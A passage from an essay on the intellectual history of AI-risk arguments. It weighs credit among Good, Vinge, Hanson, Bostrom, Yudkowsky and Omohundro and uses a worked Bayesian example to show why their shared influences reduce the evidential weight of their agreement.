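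In the same post, Muehlhauser pointed out that in 2003 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published a theory similar to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. It added the agent's own decision process to a causal diagram of Pearl's kind. Muehlhauser didn't think Yudkowsky had seen it. A commenter agreed that the two theories looked very similar, but noted that Spohn didn't treat a decision as an algorithm that may run in several places, and so couldn't give a good reason to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The diagram therefore predates LessWrong, but the idea of treating a decision as a shared computation still seems to be Yudkowsky's.

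Originality mattered for practical reasons. One commenter said that people deciding whether to fund Yudkowsky's institute used the Sequences as evidence of his talent. Another, who hadn't read them, said the post and the argument about it had made them less likely to donate. For a reader who organised a local meetup, seeming too original was the problem, because newcomers might take a group that got its ideas from a website for "some wacko internet cult". This reader found the post's academic references useful. Someone else suggested a script for talking to newcomers that began with Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and went on to Turing, Good and the Enigma code.

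### The 2023 chapter

In a 2023 chapter for an academic audience, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone treat nearly everything before 2000 as speculation. They describe a shift towards rigorous reasoning in the 2000s, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two main figures, and say that much of the discussion happened in that decade's online communities.

The chapter draws too sharp a contrast between the periods. It credits Bostrom with the problem of a machine that does what we asked in a way we would hate, and illustrates it with the paperclip story. But that story is a thought experiment, like Wiener's bottle factory of 1960, and is no more formal. The astronomer Martin Rees had placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden and his co-authors call that scepticism perfectly reasonable, but the texts of the 2000s had no experimental support either.

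The chapter also credits Omohundro with the drives towards survival and resources, probably because he published them where scholars would find them. Yudkowsky therefore gets too little credit for convergent subgoals, although the chapter otherwise treats him as one of the two central figures in its history.

### Who had read whom

Good, Vinge, Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro look like six separate witnesses only if we ignore how much they knew of one another. By the end of 2008 they had these connections:

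| Writer | Whose ideas he had met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | None of the other five, as far as dated texts show | Hanson invited him to the 1998 discussion, but he didn't comment |
| Vinge | Good, Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | He quoted Good in 1993 and answered the others in 1998 |
| Hanson | Good, Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | He ran the 1998 discussion and later shared a blog with Yudkowsky |
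| Bostrom | Good, Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky | He commented on Vinge's essay, which quotes Good, and cited Yudkowsky in 2002 and 2003 |
| Yudkowsky | Good, Vinge, Hanson, Bostrom, Omohundro | He cited the first two, argued with Hanson and Bostrom for years, and had Omohundro as an adviser to his institute |
| Omohundro | Good, Yudkowsky | He quoted Good in 2007 and had heard Yudkowsky speak |

In twelve of the fifteen possible pairs among these six people, at least one man had encountered the other's ideas. The other three pair Omohundro with Vinge, Hanson and Bostrom, and he has no documented link to any of them by that date. There may have been undocumented links, since most of the list's first five years are missing.

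Credit also depends on the order of events. Good took none of his ideas from the other five, and Vinge's ideas count as partly independent of Good's. Minsky's early warning about self-improving programs isn't clearly independent of Vinge, since Minsky published it in an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*. Yudkowsky started from Vinge's ideas, and nobody can now completely separate his contributions from those of Bostrom and Hanson.

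The six men therefore represent one line of thought on the runaway, and perhaps part of a second. Yudkowsky and Omohundro give two derivations of the conclusion about survival and resources, but the conclusion itself may have had one source. A reasonable estimate for these claims together is two or three separate lines. Wiener adds another on the danger of literal instructions, although he and Good were in touch, and Cade may add one on the arms race.

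### What their agreement is worth

A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that a person who thinks about a claim alone will accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Each such person who accepts it doubles the odds that it is true. Starting from even odds:

Six separate thinkers: 2⁶ = 64 to 1

Two separate thinkers: 2² = 4 to 1

If the other four would have followed the first two whether or not the claim was true, their agreement adds no evidence. But they did some thinking of their own, so it adds some, though less than four independent judgments would. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for a question like this.

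People who considered the claim and rejected it count as well. On the same assumptions, someone who thinks alone rejects a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. One independent critic therefore reduces odds of 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1:

4 × (0.40 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 2.3

A timeline that lists only believers will make the case look stronger than it is, however accurate each entry may be.

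None of this shows that the arguments are wrong. Someone who learns an argument from a friend can still check its steps, and an argument can be sound even if only one person ever thought of it. People in the circle were also free to disagree. Hanson had been on the Extropians list since it began, had read the same texts and had argued with Yudkowsky for ten years, and in 2008 he still didn't believe that one project's AI would suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.
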